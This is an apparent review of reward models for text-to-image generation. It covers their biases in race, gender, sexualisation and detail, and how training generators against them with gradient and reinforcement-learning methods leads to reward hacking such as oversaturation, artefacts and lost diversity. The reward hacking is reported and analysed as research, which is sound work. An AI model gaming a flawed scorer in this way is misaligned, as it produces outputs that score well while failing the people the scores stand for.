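Such pairs need no new human labels. The researchers made 37,444 of them from five existing datasets by swapping the colours of two objects, reversing a relation such as "above", or changing a number by one. They trained Qwen3-2B on a mix of these and 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageReward, using the usual loss.

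The new scorer averaged 85.3 per cent on the visual tests, almost exactly what the base model had scored before preference training. It predicted 66.3 per cent of people's choices on ImageReward's pairs, the same as a version without the extra pairs. Turning the same visual data into ordinary question-and-answer training worked less well, scoring 82.2 per cent on the visual tests and 65.2 per cent on preferences.

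The tests have the same format as the new training pairs, so part of the gain could come from familiarity with the format. A scorer might also learn that some kinds of caption are usually wrong, and keeping the picture the same does not prevent this. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the extra pairs also raised accuracy from 62.4 to 68.0 per cent on a different test, which compares two generated pictures for one prompt and uses human labels for which one follows the prompt better. Accuracy on actions rose by 6.9 points on that test, although none of the new pairs had targeted actions.

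The new scorer was also more useful for choosing pictures. The GenEval benchmark uses prompts such as "a photo of four stop signs" and automatically checks the resulting pictures. When scorers were used to pick the best of 50 pictures from the fast generator SD-Turbo, the new scorer reached 64.5 per cent on GenEval, compared with 62.4 per cent for HPSv3. With FLUX.1 Schnell, another fast generator, it reached 78.1 per cent. Plain CLIP came second with 75.7 per cent, ahead of every scorer trained on ordinary preference pairs.

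In best-of-n, the version without the extra pairs was only slightly worse. The difference was much larger with reinforcement learning. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against that version lowered its GenEval accuracy from about 46 per cent after 10 rounds to about 39 per cent after 50. With the extra pairs, accuracy reached 61.5 per cent. Average ratings from the LAION predictor were the same for both, so the closer match to the prompt did not measurably reduce attractiveness. A generator trained against HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when asked for a flat vector logo on a white one.

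The extra pairs do not fully solve the problem. On one of the two tests of spatial relations, the new scorer got 74.5 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent without the extra pairs and 87.3 per cent for the base model. With SmolVLM2, the extra pairs recovered only about 4 of the 7 points lost in preference training. Su and colleagues also leave open what share of the training data such pairs should make up when the model or the preference dataset is larger.

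### Low scores for rich detail

A scorer that does attend to the prompt may do so in the wrong way. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers based on CLIP and BLIP underrate pictures with much more in them than the prompt mentions. CLIP's training rewards it for telling which caption belongs to which picture, and a short caption leaves out most of what a rich picture contains. The researchers express this with a rough formula:

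CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in text × information in picture)

Suppose a prompt contains 10 units of information and a picture includes all of them. If the picture also contains 10 units that are not in the prompt, it scores 10/√(10 × 20), or about 0.71. If it contains 30 extra units, it scores 10/√(10 × 40), or 0.5, although it depicts the prompt just as fully. CLIP does not calculate these quantities, so the formula is only an analogy for its behaviour.

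To test the idea, the researchers had a language model add detail to simple prompts and gave both versions to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The average CLIP score fell from 0.340 for pictures from the simple prompts to 0.326 for pictures from the detailed ones, and the average ImageReward score fell from 0.955 to 0.914. The HPSv2 and PickScore averages barely changed, while the LAION predictor's average rose from 6.56 to 6.78. Added detail can change the subject of a picture, so part of the drop in CLIP and ImageReward scores may reflect a worse match with the original request.

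Ba and colleagues then made a dataset of 360,000 detailed pictures and combined it with pairs from PickScore's data, so that each prompt had a rejected picture, a preferred one and a detailed one. They trained two new scorers on these triples. The first measures how fully a picture shows what its prompt describes, without penalizing anything extra, and the second scores the picture without using the prompt. The table shows how often several scorers ranked the pictures in the intended order.

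| Scorer | Preferred above rejected | Detailed above preferred |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| LAION predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| The two new scorers combined | 66.4% | 100% |

Only the first column records human choices. The researchers ranked the detailed picture first in every triple by rule, and made these pictures with newer generators than most of those in PickScore's data. A perfect result in the second column may therefore mean that the new scorers detect which pictures came from newer generators. The new scorers did worse than PickScore on human choices. HPSv2 and PickScore also ranked the detailed picture higher about three-quarters of the time, so they do not generally penalise detail. The penalty is clearest in CLIP and ImageReward.

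A small user study gives better evidence that people like the added detail. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred pictures from a generator trained on the picture-only scorer 71 per cent of the time against the original generator, and 62 per cent of the time against one trained on PickScore. Training on PickScore also made the generator worse at drawing objects in the right colour, lowering its GenEval score for this from 0.80 to 0.74.

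### Changes to the people in a picture

The prompt usually leaves a person's race, clothing and pose open, so the scorer's own tendencies can determine them. In April 2026, Abdel Magid and colleagues examined how optimising for a higher score affects such details. They used three single-step image generators and left their weights unchanged. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted it along the scorer's gradient to raise the resulting picture's score. For comparison, they did the same with a simple measure of fine detail that involves no training data.

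In the first experiment, the prompts named the subject's race and gender and an everyday activity, such as holding a phone. An automatic classifier checked the pictures for sexual content before and after optimisation. Optimisation with PickScore raised the share of sexualised pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. Exposed skin also increased more than twice as much for women as for men. Some clothed subjects became nude, although the prompt had not asked for nudity and the original picture already matched the prompt.

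In the second experiment, the prompts named only an occupation, such as a doctor at work. The researchers searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender, then optimised from there. After optimisation with HPSv2, a classifier labelled the person as White in 86 per cent of the pictures that had originally shown a Black person. The figure was 81 per cent with ImageReward, 33 per cent with plain CLIP, 10 per cent with the simple measure of detail and 8 per cent with PickScore. Pictures of White people almost always still showed a White person afterwards, 99 per cent of the time with HPSv2. Optimising with ImageReward also turned more than 39 per cent of the women into men.

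The classifier compares each picture's CLIP encoding with those of real portraits whose subjects had stated their race. Optimising against a CLIP-based scorer might therefore change the classifier's result without changing the person pictured. That cannot be the main explanation, because ImageReward is based on BLIP and had nearly the same effect as HPSv2, while PickScore is based on CLIP and had almost no effect. No scorer was the most biased on every measure, since PickScore was the worst for sexualisation but among the best at preserving the race of Black subjects.

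To find the cause, Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the scores given to pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally scored pictures of White people highest, even with prompts such as "dishonest". Several scorers also rated men higher for occupations in which most American workers are men, and women higher where most are women. The researchers conclude that the scorers partly reward pictures for resembling what is most common in their data, which would also explain why optimisation moves different starting pictures towards the same kind of person.

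A scorer's preferences on generated faces may not hold for real photographs. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, slightly lightened and darkened the skin in pictures and left the rest unchanged. On 54 generated pictures, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin, and choosing the best of four shifted the average by about one step on a six-step scale of skin types. This shift disappeared on photographs of 210 real people. The predictor usually scored the unaltered photograph highest, and it penalised lighter or darker skin about as much as a similar change to the background. PickScore did the same, but it gave photographs higher scores after strong blurring.

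Xu does not treat this as a refutation, because race involves much more than skin lightness. The caution applies mostly to the score gaps between matched pictures, whose subjects are synthetic. It matters less for the optimisation experiments, because developers use these scorers to improve generated pictures.

### Whose preferences do the data record?

The LAION predictor can spread the taste of a few people. Schuhmann chose its design by looking at the results and gave the three datasets equal weight because that suited his taste. The competition photographs and their votes come from an English-language website. Fifty volunteers supplied 87 per cent of the ratings for the AI-generated pictures, and according to the documentation, their taste leans towards fantasy, science and the "nerdy". Eighteen volunteers rated the web images.

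Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient Greek and Roman collections. In a second collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, reached the threshold, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. The medium may explain part of these differences, since the predictor also gave low scores to photographs of sculptures and other objects.

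Averaging the ratings also removed information about how much voters disagreed. In the photography competition, the pictures that divided voters most were often the unconventional ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that the original dataset kept every vote for this reason, whereas the predictor learned only the average. It therefore gives a picture that half the voters love and half dislike the same score as one that everybody finds ordinary.

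HPSv3's developers chose their judges more carefully, but their method favours shared taste. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs, and new annotators had to agree with them on at least 16 of 20. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and the developers trained only on pairs with very high agreement. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5 per cent, compared with 59.9 per cent for HPSv2's data. Filtering the pairs this way makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many cases in which people reasonably differ. The developers also chose their internet photographs with an aesthetic predictor, keeping the top 10 per cent in each category, so an earlier scorer helped determine which photographs counted as good for the new one.

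Even a scorer that predicts people's choices accurately can narrow what a generator produces. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one style and 40 per cent prefer another. The Bradley-Terry model represents this split as a score gap of about 0.41. If a generator starts out using the two styles equally often, optimising it against these scores with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more popular style by about 58. The generator then uses that style in 98 per cent of its pictures, leaving only 2 per cent for the style that 40 per cent of people prefer.

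## What happens when an image generator is trained against a scorer?

Training an image generator against a scorer usually improves its pictures at first. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a mix of the scorers PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic predictor. When prompted for a raccoon washing dishes, the original model drew the scene correctly less than half the time, while the trained model almost always did. With longer training, generators tend to produce oversaturated colours, malformed objects or nearly identical pictures, even as the score keeps rising.

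### Training with the scorer's gradient

Developers can train a generator with the scorer's gradient or with its scores alone, and *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) classifies the methods this way. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a network that predicts a person's preference has a gradient, although the preference itself does not. For a 512-by-512-pixel colour image, that gradient has 786,432 numbers, one for each colour value.

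To reach the generator's weights, the gradient has to pass back through the sampling steps, of which there are often 50. ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, avoids most of this chain. It stops the sampler at a random step near the end and estimates the finished picture in one jump:

estimated picture = (noisy picture − σ × predicted noise) / α

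Here α and σ are the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture at that step. The scorer rates the estimate, and the gradient passes back through a single run of the network.

Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), runs all the sampling steps and scores the finished image. The gradient can pass back through all 50 steps or only the last few. Using fewer steps worked better, apparently because gradients grew too large over long chains. If each step multiplied the gradient by 1.2, 50 steps would multiply it by about 9,000. Using only the last step gave the highest reward for a given amount of computing power. Training through that one step still changed the entire image, because the sampler uses the same weights at every step.

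### Training on scores alone

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats each sampling step as a decision. The sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, so the network's output defines a probability distribution over the next, slightly cleaner picture. The only reward is the score of the finished picture. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the gradient of the average score as

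average of [ r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

where c is the prompt, xₜ is the picture with t steps left, x₀ is the finished picture and r is its score.

Suppose the network predicts a brightness of 0.50 for one pixel and the random noise makes it 0.52. If training subtracts the average score first, a picture that scores above average moves the prediction towards 0.52, and one that scores below average moves it away. The same score applies to every pixel at every step, so training needs many pictures to separate helpful changes from irrelevant ones. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that DDPO can reuse pictures from a slightly older version of the generator if it weights each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

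DDPO is much slower than the gradient methods. It reached a LAION score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored pictures, and Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised the same score more than 200 times faster. But reinforcement learning works with any score, including one from a program with no usable gradient.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from language-model training. The generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, and each picture receives an advantage:

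advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Flow models need one further change because their samplers normally add no noise after the start, so they make no random choices for training to reinforce. Flow-GRPO adds noise at each step and adjusts the predicted direction to compensate (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Pref-GRPO*).

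Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, list rewards that the developers of these methods used.

| Method | Year | Uses the scorer's gradient | Rewards include |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 2023 | Yes | ImageReward |
| DRaFT | 2023 | Yes | PickScore, HPSv2 |
| DDPO | 2023 | No | LAION predictor, similarity of prompt and caption |
| Flow-GRPO | 2025 | No | PickScore, GenEval's automatic checks |
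| DanceGRPO | 2025 | No | HPSv2.1, CLIP |

### Do direct gradients make exploitation easier?

According to Hong and colleagues, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues suggested in 2024 that generators trained with a scorer's gradient learn to exploit the scorer. This is plausible because the gradient identifies every pixel change that would raise the score, including changes people would not care about. Clark and colleagues showed how this can happen when they used DRaFT to fool an image classifier. They asked the generator for a mouse and rewarded it when the classifier labelled the result a cat. The animals mostly kept their shape but gained cat-like textures.

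Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *FAIL*. They trained FLUX.1-dev against a fixed copy of HPSv3, once with its gradient and once with only its scores. They then measured how well the pictures followed their prompts, using the benchmarks UniGenBench and DPG-Bench.

| Training | HPSv3 score | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.71 | 51.84 | 76.74 |
| Imitation of a stronger generator's pictures | 9.28 | 58.22 | 80.34 |
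| HPSv3, with its gradient | 12.21 | 58.50 | 82.15 |
| HPSv3, scores alone | 12.56 | 61.27 | 84.11 |

Training on scores alone gave a higher HPSv3 score and better prompt following, which supports the hypothesis. Ma, Li and colleagues call the gradient run reward hacking because it followed prompts less well than their own method, which scored 62.17 on UniGenBench. But the gradient run did better than the untrained model on every measure in the table. Their own method starts by imitating a stronger generator's pictures. If the HPSv3 runs did too, almost all of the gradient run's UniGenBench gain came from imitation. The score-only run may also have benefited from a KL penalty, which their gradient method lacks.

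Other results from the same researchers point the other way. They trained a weaker reward model to tell the stronger generator's pictures from FLUX's, then froze it and trained a generator against it. After 50 steps, the gradient run had risen to 59.76 on UniGenBench, while the score-only run had reached 55.81, below the score from imitation alone. By 400 steps, the gradient run had fallen to 57.97.

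Their own method trains the generator alongside a discriminator, a network that keeps learning to tell the two generators' pictures apart. Training on the discriminator's scores alone collapsed after about 450 steps, whereas gradient training was still improving at 2,000. A scorer that keeps learning can correct some of its errors, so this result may not apply to a fixed scorer such as HPSv3.

Training on scores alone can also continue until the pictures get worse by another measure. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward with the prompt "four wolves in the park", the pictures' LAION score began to drop within the first 25,000 scored pictures. They called the drop significant but not severe. The LAION predictor does not use the prompt, so the drop could partly result from fitting four wolves into the picture.

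Direct gradients clearly raise the score faster, so a run of fixed length is more likely to continue past the point where image quality peaks. It is much less certain whether they harm quality more at the same score, because the evidence comes mainly from one pair of runs.

### What different rewards do to the pictures

Hong and colleagues tested how much the outcome depends on the reward. They used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro-1B, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that builds a picture from discrete tokens, much as a language model builds a text. There were four rewards:

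- HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects in the prompt appear in the picture
- a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

The researchers trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight measures of quality throughout. Each reward mainly improved measures of its own kind. Training with HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and LAION scores but lowered scores for correct objects and meaning. Training with the detector or the fine-tuned vision-language model did the opposite, raising their own scores but lowering those from HPSv2, the LAION predictor and DeQA, a measure of technical image quality. PickScore and two other general measures did not improve consistently with any reward.

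The HPSv2 run's measurements began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. By then the pictures had become more vivid, often with unrealistic, oversaturated colour. The detector and the vision-language model led to less variety and to plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still oversaturated.

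Training against each of the four rewards produced pictures with structural artefacts, such as tennis rackets with impossible frames, people with extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. A picture can have such a fault and still have attractive colours and every object in the prompt. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, the researchers saw similar trends, and none of the rewards reduced the artefacts.

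### Can scorers recognise malformed pictures?

To find out why training did not remove these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but people had judged that one contained artefacts and the other did not. The table shows how often several scorers gave the clean picture the higher score, counting a tie as half correct.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
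|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned vision-language model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

On 202 pairs, random guessing would usually give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57. HPSv2 was no better than chance, and the LAION predictor tended to give higher scores to the flawed pictures. Grounding DINO's accuracy was similar to HPSv2's, but this was because it gave both pictures the same score in 71 per cent of pairs. When the scores differed, it was right 78 per cent of the time. A generator trained on it is seldom rewarded for drawing a limb badly, though it usually gains nothing from drawing one correctly.

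The researchers added their own scorer, ArtifactReward, which uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without changing its weights. They started with a simple question, whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts, and tried it on about 200 labelled examples. An automatic procedure then examined the model's mistakes, rewrote the question and kept the versions that worked best. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability of the answer "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

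The paper does not state that the examples used to improve the question were separate from the 202 test pairs. If they overlapped, 0.80 may overstate the scorer's accuracy on new pictures. The training results are therefore more informative. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the other rewards, retrained the generators and tested them on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

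| Reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |

Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 raised realism considerably at both sizes but lowered the aesthetic score. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. Adding ArtifactReward to the detector, which had not encouraged vivid colour, raised realism without lowering the aesthetic score.

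The table also only partly supports the claim that training on HPSv2 made the pictures worse. The training raised the small model's realism and aesthetics, despite the artefacts, but lowered realism and consistency with the prompt for the larger model, which started out more realistic. A weak generator may have enough to learn from a flawed scorer that the gains outweigh the damage.

The results also depend on which test is used. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports that on EvalAlign, another automatic test, faithfulness fell slightly after HPSv2 training, from 0.764 to 0.757 for the small model and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the larger one. Adding ArtifactReward raised these scores to 0.930 and 1.068. Both tests rely on vision-language models, so people might not see improvements of the same size.

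### Why tiny differences in score can drive training

Wang, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts, with a group of eight pictures for each. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but the pictures became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. Step 160 here can't be compared with step 1,200 in Hong's experiment, because the generators and training settings were different. With UnifiedReward, a scorer built on a vision-language model, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark.

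The researchers trace the problem to the way GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four pictures for the same prompt score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their average is 0.3015 and their standard deviation is about 0.00112, so the advantage of the top picture is

(0.303 − 0.3015) / 0.00112 ≈ 1.34

Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the top picture the same advantage, so the update is equally strong whether the best picture is far better than the others or only slightly better. Wang, Li and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage". In their runs, HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores than UnifiedReward and failed sooner, as this explanation predicts, though two scorers are too few to establish a pattern.

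Razin and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning is slow when a policy's outputs all have similar scores. Normalising the scores by division removes this delay, even when the scores are similar because the pictures are equally good.

Random errors in such small gaps would mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a consistent bias would add up. If HPSv2 gives an extra 0.001 to slightly more vivid pictures for every prompt, normalisation turns that into a strong push towards vividness at every step. The same bias would matter much less in a group whose images differed widely in quality, because quality would then largely determine the ranking.

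### Counting wins instead of scores

Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. A group of eight requires 28 comparisons. The researchers argue that win rates spread the rewards between 0 and 1, so small fluctuations in score have less influence.

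This cannot be the full explanation, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation. Four pictures in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the top one again has an advantage of 1.34. Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. With raw scores, a picture that scores far above seven nearly equal ones has an advantage of about 2.6. With win rates, the top picture of eight in a clear order has an advantage of about 1.5, however high its score.

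The researchers tested the effect of win rates separately by training on win rates calculated from ordinary UnifiedReward scores. The table compares this run with their others, using UniGenBench and GenEval to measure prompt following.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | LAION predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
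| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Converting the scores to win rates substantially reduced the drift towards dark pictures, even though the scorer and its ranking of the pictures stayed the same. It raised the UniGenBench score by only 0.7 points. Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1 points, so most of the measured improvement came from better comparisons. Wang, Li and colleagues, however, consider the change of objective the main source of stability.

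Pref-GRPO still worked well when the researchers reversed 10 per cent of the judge's decisions at random, scoring 67.92 on UniGenBench. Calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. The researchers created UniGenBench themselves, and its automatic judge agreed with the majority of five people on 83 per cent of the sampled checks. The improvement on GenEval, which others developed, makes it less likely that the result depends on the researchers' own benchmark.

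The HPSv2 row of the table shows that scores from PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor all rose during HPSv2 training, while both measures of prompt following fell. Many of the lost points on GenEval came from errors in counting objects and giving each the right attributes. Scorers trained on similar preferences can miss the same faults, so their agreement is weak evidence that a generator has improved.

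### Four scorers under the same training

Ma, Shui and colleagues, who developed HPSv3, used DanceGRPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately against ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, with the same settings and 300 iterations for each run. They report that training against each scorer improved the images. The generator trained on HPSv2 often added meaningless accessories, objects not mentioned in the prompt, and decorative spots and light effects. The one trained on HPSv3 did this much less and produced more natural colours, smoother lighting and fewer distortions.

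The developers of one of the scorers made this comparison by looking at example pictures, without measuring quality. The generators were trained for the same number of iterations, but one may still have been optimised more than the other. HPSv3 might have looked better partly because its generator had moved less far from its starting point. The researchers did not report KL divergence, which measures how far a generator has moved.

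HPSv2's bias towards striking pictures is better established, because it appears with several training methods and generators. Clark and colleagues found that training Stable Diffusion with HPSv2's gradient made its pictures more colourful and less photorealistic. Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead and saw oversaturation in Janus-Pro, as did Wang, Li and colleagues in FLUX. The scorer is therefore a more likely cause than any one training method.

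Oversaturation can occur even when the generator isn't trained against the scorer. Ma, Shui and colleagues also tried repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring picture, blending it with noise and generating new versions from it. When they used PickScore to score the pictures, the results were oversaturated and did not match their prompts well.

### Lost diversity

A generator can also earn a high score by producing almost the same picture every time. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion against the LAION predictor with 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The pictures improved at first, but with every training method they tried, the generator eventually produced very similar high-scoring images.

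An accurate scorer does not prevent the generator from losing variety, and without a KL penalty the loss can be complete. If a prompt allows 1,000 different pictures that all score between 7.9 and 8.0, the generator gets the highest average score by always producing the single best one, even though this raises the average by at most 0.1.

Group normalisation may speed up the loss of diversity. As the pictures for a prompt become more alike, their scores move closer together, but dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages just as large. Training therefore favours the top-scoring picture in each group just as strongly, even when the differences are trivial.

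Variety can also disappear across prompts. After Clark and colleagues trained a generator against HPSv2 using only the 45 animal names, it applied the style it had learned to other subjects. Their larger model, trained on hundreds of thousands of prompts, sometimes drew richly detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple style. A scorer that uses the prompt could in principle penalise that mismatch. But these scorers all rate one picture at a time, so their average score cannot show that a generator keeps producing the same picture for the same prompt.

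## Do larger image scorers stop being exploited?

HPSv2 and the LAION predictor, which generators exploited easily, are small networks built on CLIP. Developers now build scorers on vision-language models with billions of parameters, in one case 72 billion. Training with larger scorers has usually made generators follow prompts better, but a generator can still exploit a very large scorer when that scorer is its only reward.

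### Scoring by the probability of "yes"

At the Chinese company ByteDance, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, trained scorers of five sizes, from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. A vision-language model normally writes text by giving a probability to each possible next word. Many scorers built on such models replace this output with a new layer that returns a single number. Wu and colleagues kept the original output, which they expected to make better use of what the model already knew. They give the model a prompt, two pictures made from it and an instruction, and ask whether the second picture is better than the first. The second picture's score is

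score = P("yes" | first picture, second picture, prompt, instruction)

The instruction concerns how well the image matches the prompt: whether the right objects appear, any lettering is accurate, and the style and setting fit. The scorer also learned, from examples written by a more capable model, to explain its answers. It gives its answer before the explanation, so training a generator requires only the probability of one word from the scorer.

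The first picture serves as a reference. The untrained generator makes up to 16 pictures for each prompt, and the scorer compares them to find the best two. Human evaluators gave the generator 83.6 points out of 100 when it was trained with the best two as references, and 80.6 when it was trained with the worst two. A poor reference is easy to beat, so the probability of "yes" is likely close to 1 from the start, which leaves the generator little to learn.

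Wu and colleagues trained two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, using ReFL, which passes the scorer's gradient back to the generator. Human evaluators then checked whether the pictures matched their prompts, using 240 prompts. For the video generator Seedance 1.0, people compared the trained model with the original. The video columns give the share of comparisons the trained model won minus the share it lost.

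| Scorer's parameters | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 | Video from text | Video from an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | – | – |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 | +28% | +29% |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 | +32% | +34% |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 | +41% | +37% |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 | +45% | +41% |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 | +49% | +47% |

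The benefit of a larger scorer depended on the generator. FLUX gained 3.7 points with the smallest scorer and 6.6 with the largest, while Seedream gained almost nothing with the smallest and 10.7 with the largest. Increasing the scorer from 8 to 26 billion parameters improved the full version of Seedream by 3.2 points and a version with about a fifth of the parameters by 1.8. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger generators need larger scorers.

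The "yes" format made less difference. With 8-billion-parameter scorers, replacing a numerical output with the probability of "yes" raised Seedream's result from 80.7 to 81.0, and adding the reference picture raised it to 81.6. For FLUX, the same changes raised the result from 70.8 to 71.6 and then to 73.0. These comparisons used only one scorer size, so they don't show whether an ordinary scorer would have improved as much with more parameters.

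### Does high reward variance rule out hacking?

Wu and colleagues say they "resolve the persistent challenge of 'reward hacking'". Their evidence is reward variance, the spread of the scores during training. With the two smallest scorers, the spread almost disappeared late in training, but with the largest it stayed wide. They take a narrow spread as a sign that the generator has collapsed onto uniform, high-scoring pictures, and a wide one as a sign that it is still exploring.

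A generator that always draws the same picture for a prompt gets identical scores for that prompt, so a wide spread of scores rules out that failure. It does not show that people like the pictures. A generator that oversaturates every picture, some slightly and others heavily, could get very different scores even if people disliked all the results.

The spread can even stay wide after a collapse. Wu and colleagues calculated the variance over 1,000 training iterations, which would normally include many prompts. Such a variance has two parts:

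total variance = average variance within each prompt + variance between the prompts' average scores

Suppose a generator always draws the same picture for a given prompt, and its pictures score 0.5 for half the prompts and 0.9 for the rest. The variance within each prompt is zero, but the total variance is 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.2.

A narrow spread of scores can also be harmless. The scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, so if their average is m, their variance is at most m(1 − m). The standard deviation can be as high as 0.5 when the average is 0.5, but it cannot exceed 0.1 when the average is 0.99. If a generator nearly always beats its reference pictures, its scores must therefore have a low variance, whether it has really improved or has found a flaw in the scorer.

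The spread of scores depends on both the scorer and the pictures. Razin and colleagues note that multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c². *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a successor to HPSv3 trained partly to give different scores to pictures for the same prompt. During reinforcement learning, the generator's pictures grew more alike, yet the standard deviation of the new scorer's ratings rose from 1.23 to 2.67, while HPSv3's fell from 1.07 to 0.82. The paper presents the wider spread as an advantage, because a scorer that doesn't distinguish between pictures cannot guide training. But the result also shows that a growing spread of scores is not evidence of variety in the pictures.

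Large swings in the score can also accompany hacking. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that in long training runs the score began to fluctuate strongly or levelled off, while PickScore, which the researchers used only as a check, stalled or fell. The generator sometimes added people the prompt had not mentioned, and it drifted towards an anime style.

A wide spread of scores is useful when it reflects real differences in quality. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two scorers for edited images, one on GPT-4.1's judgements and one on GPT-5's. Both were right on about 64 per cent of pairs, but the first scorer's scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53. An image editor trained on the first scorer did slightly better when GPT-4.1 judged the results, with 6.38 points against 6.29, and also did better when GPT-5 judged them.

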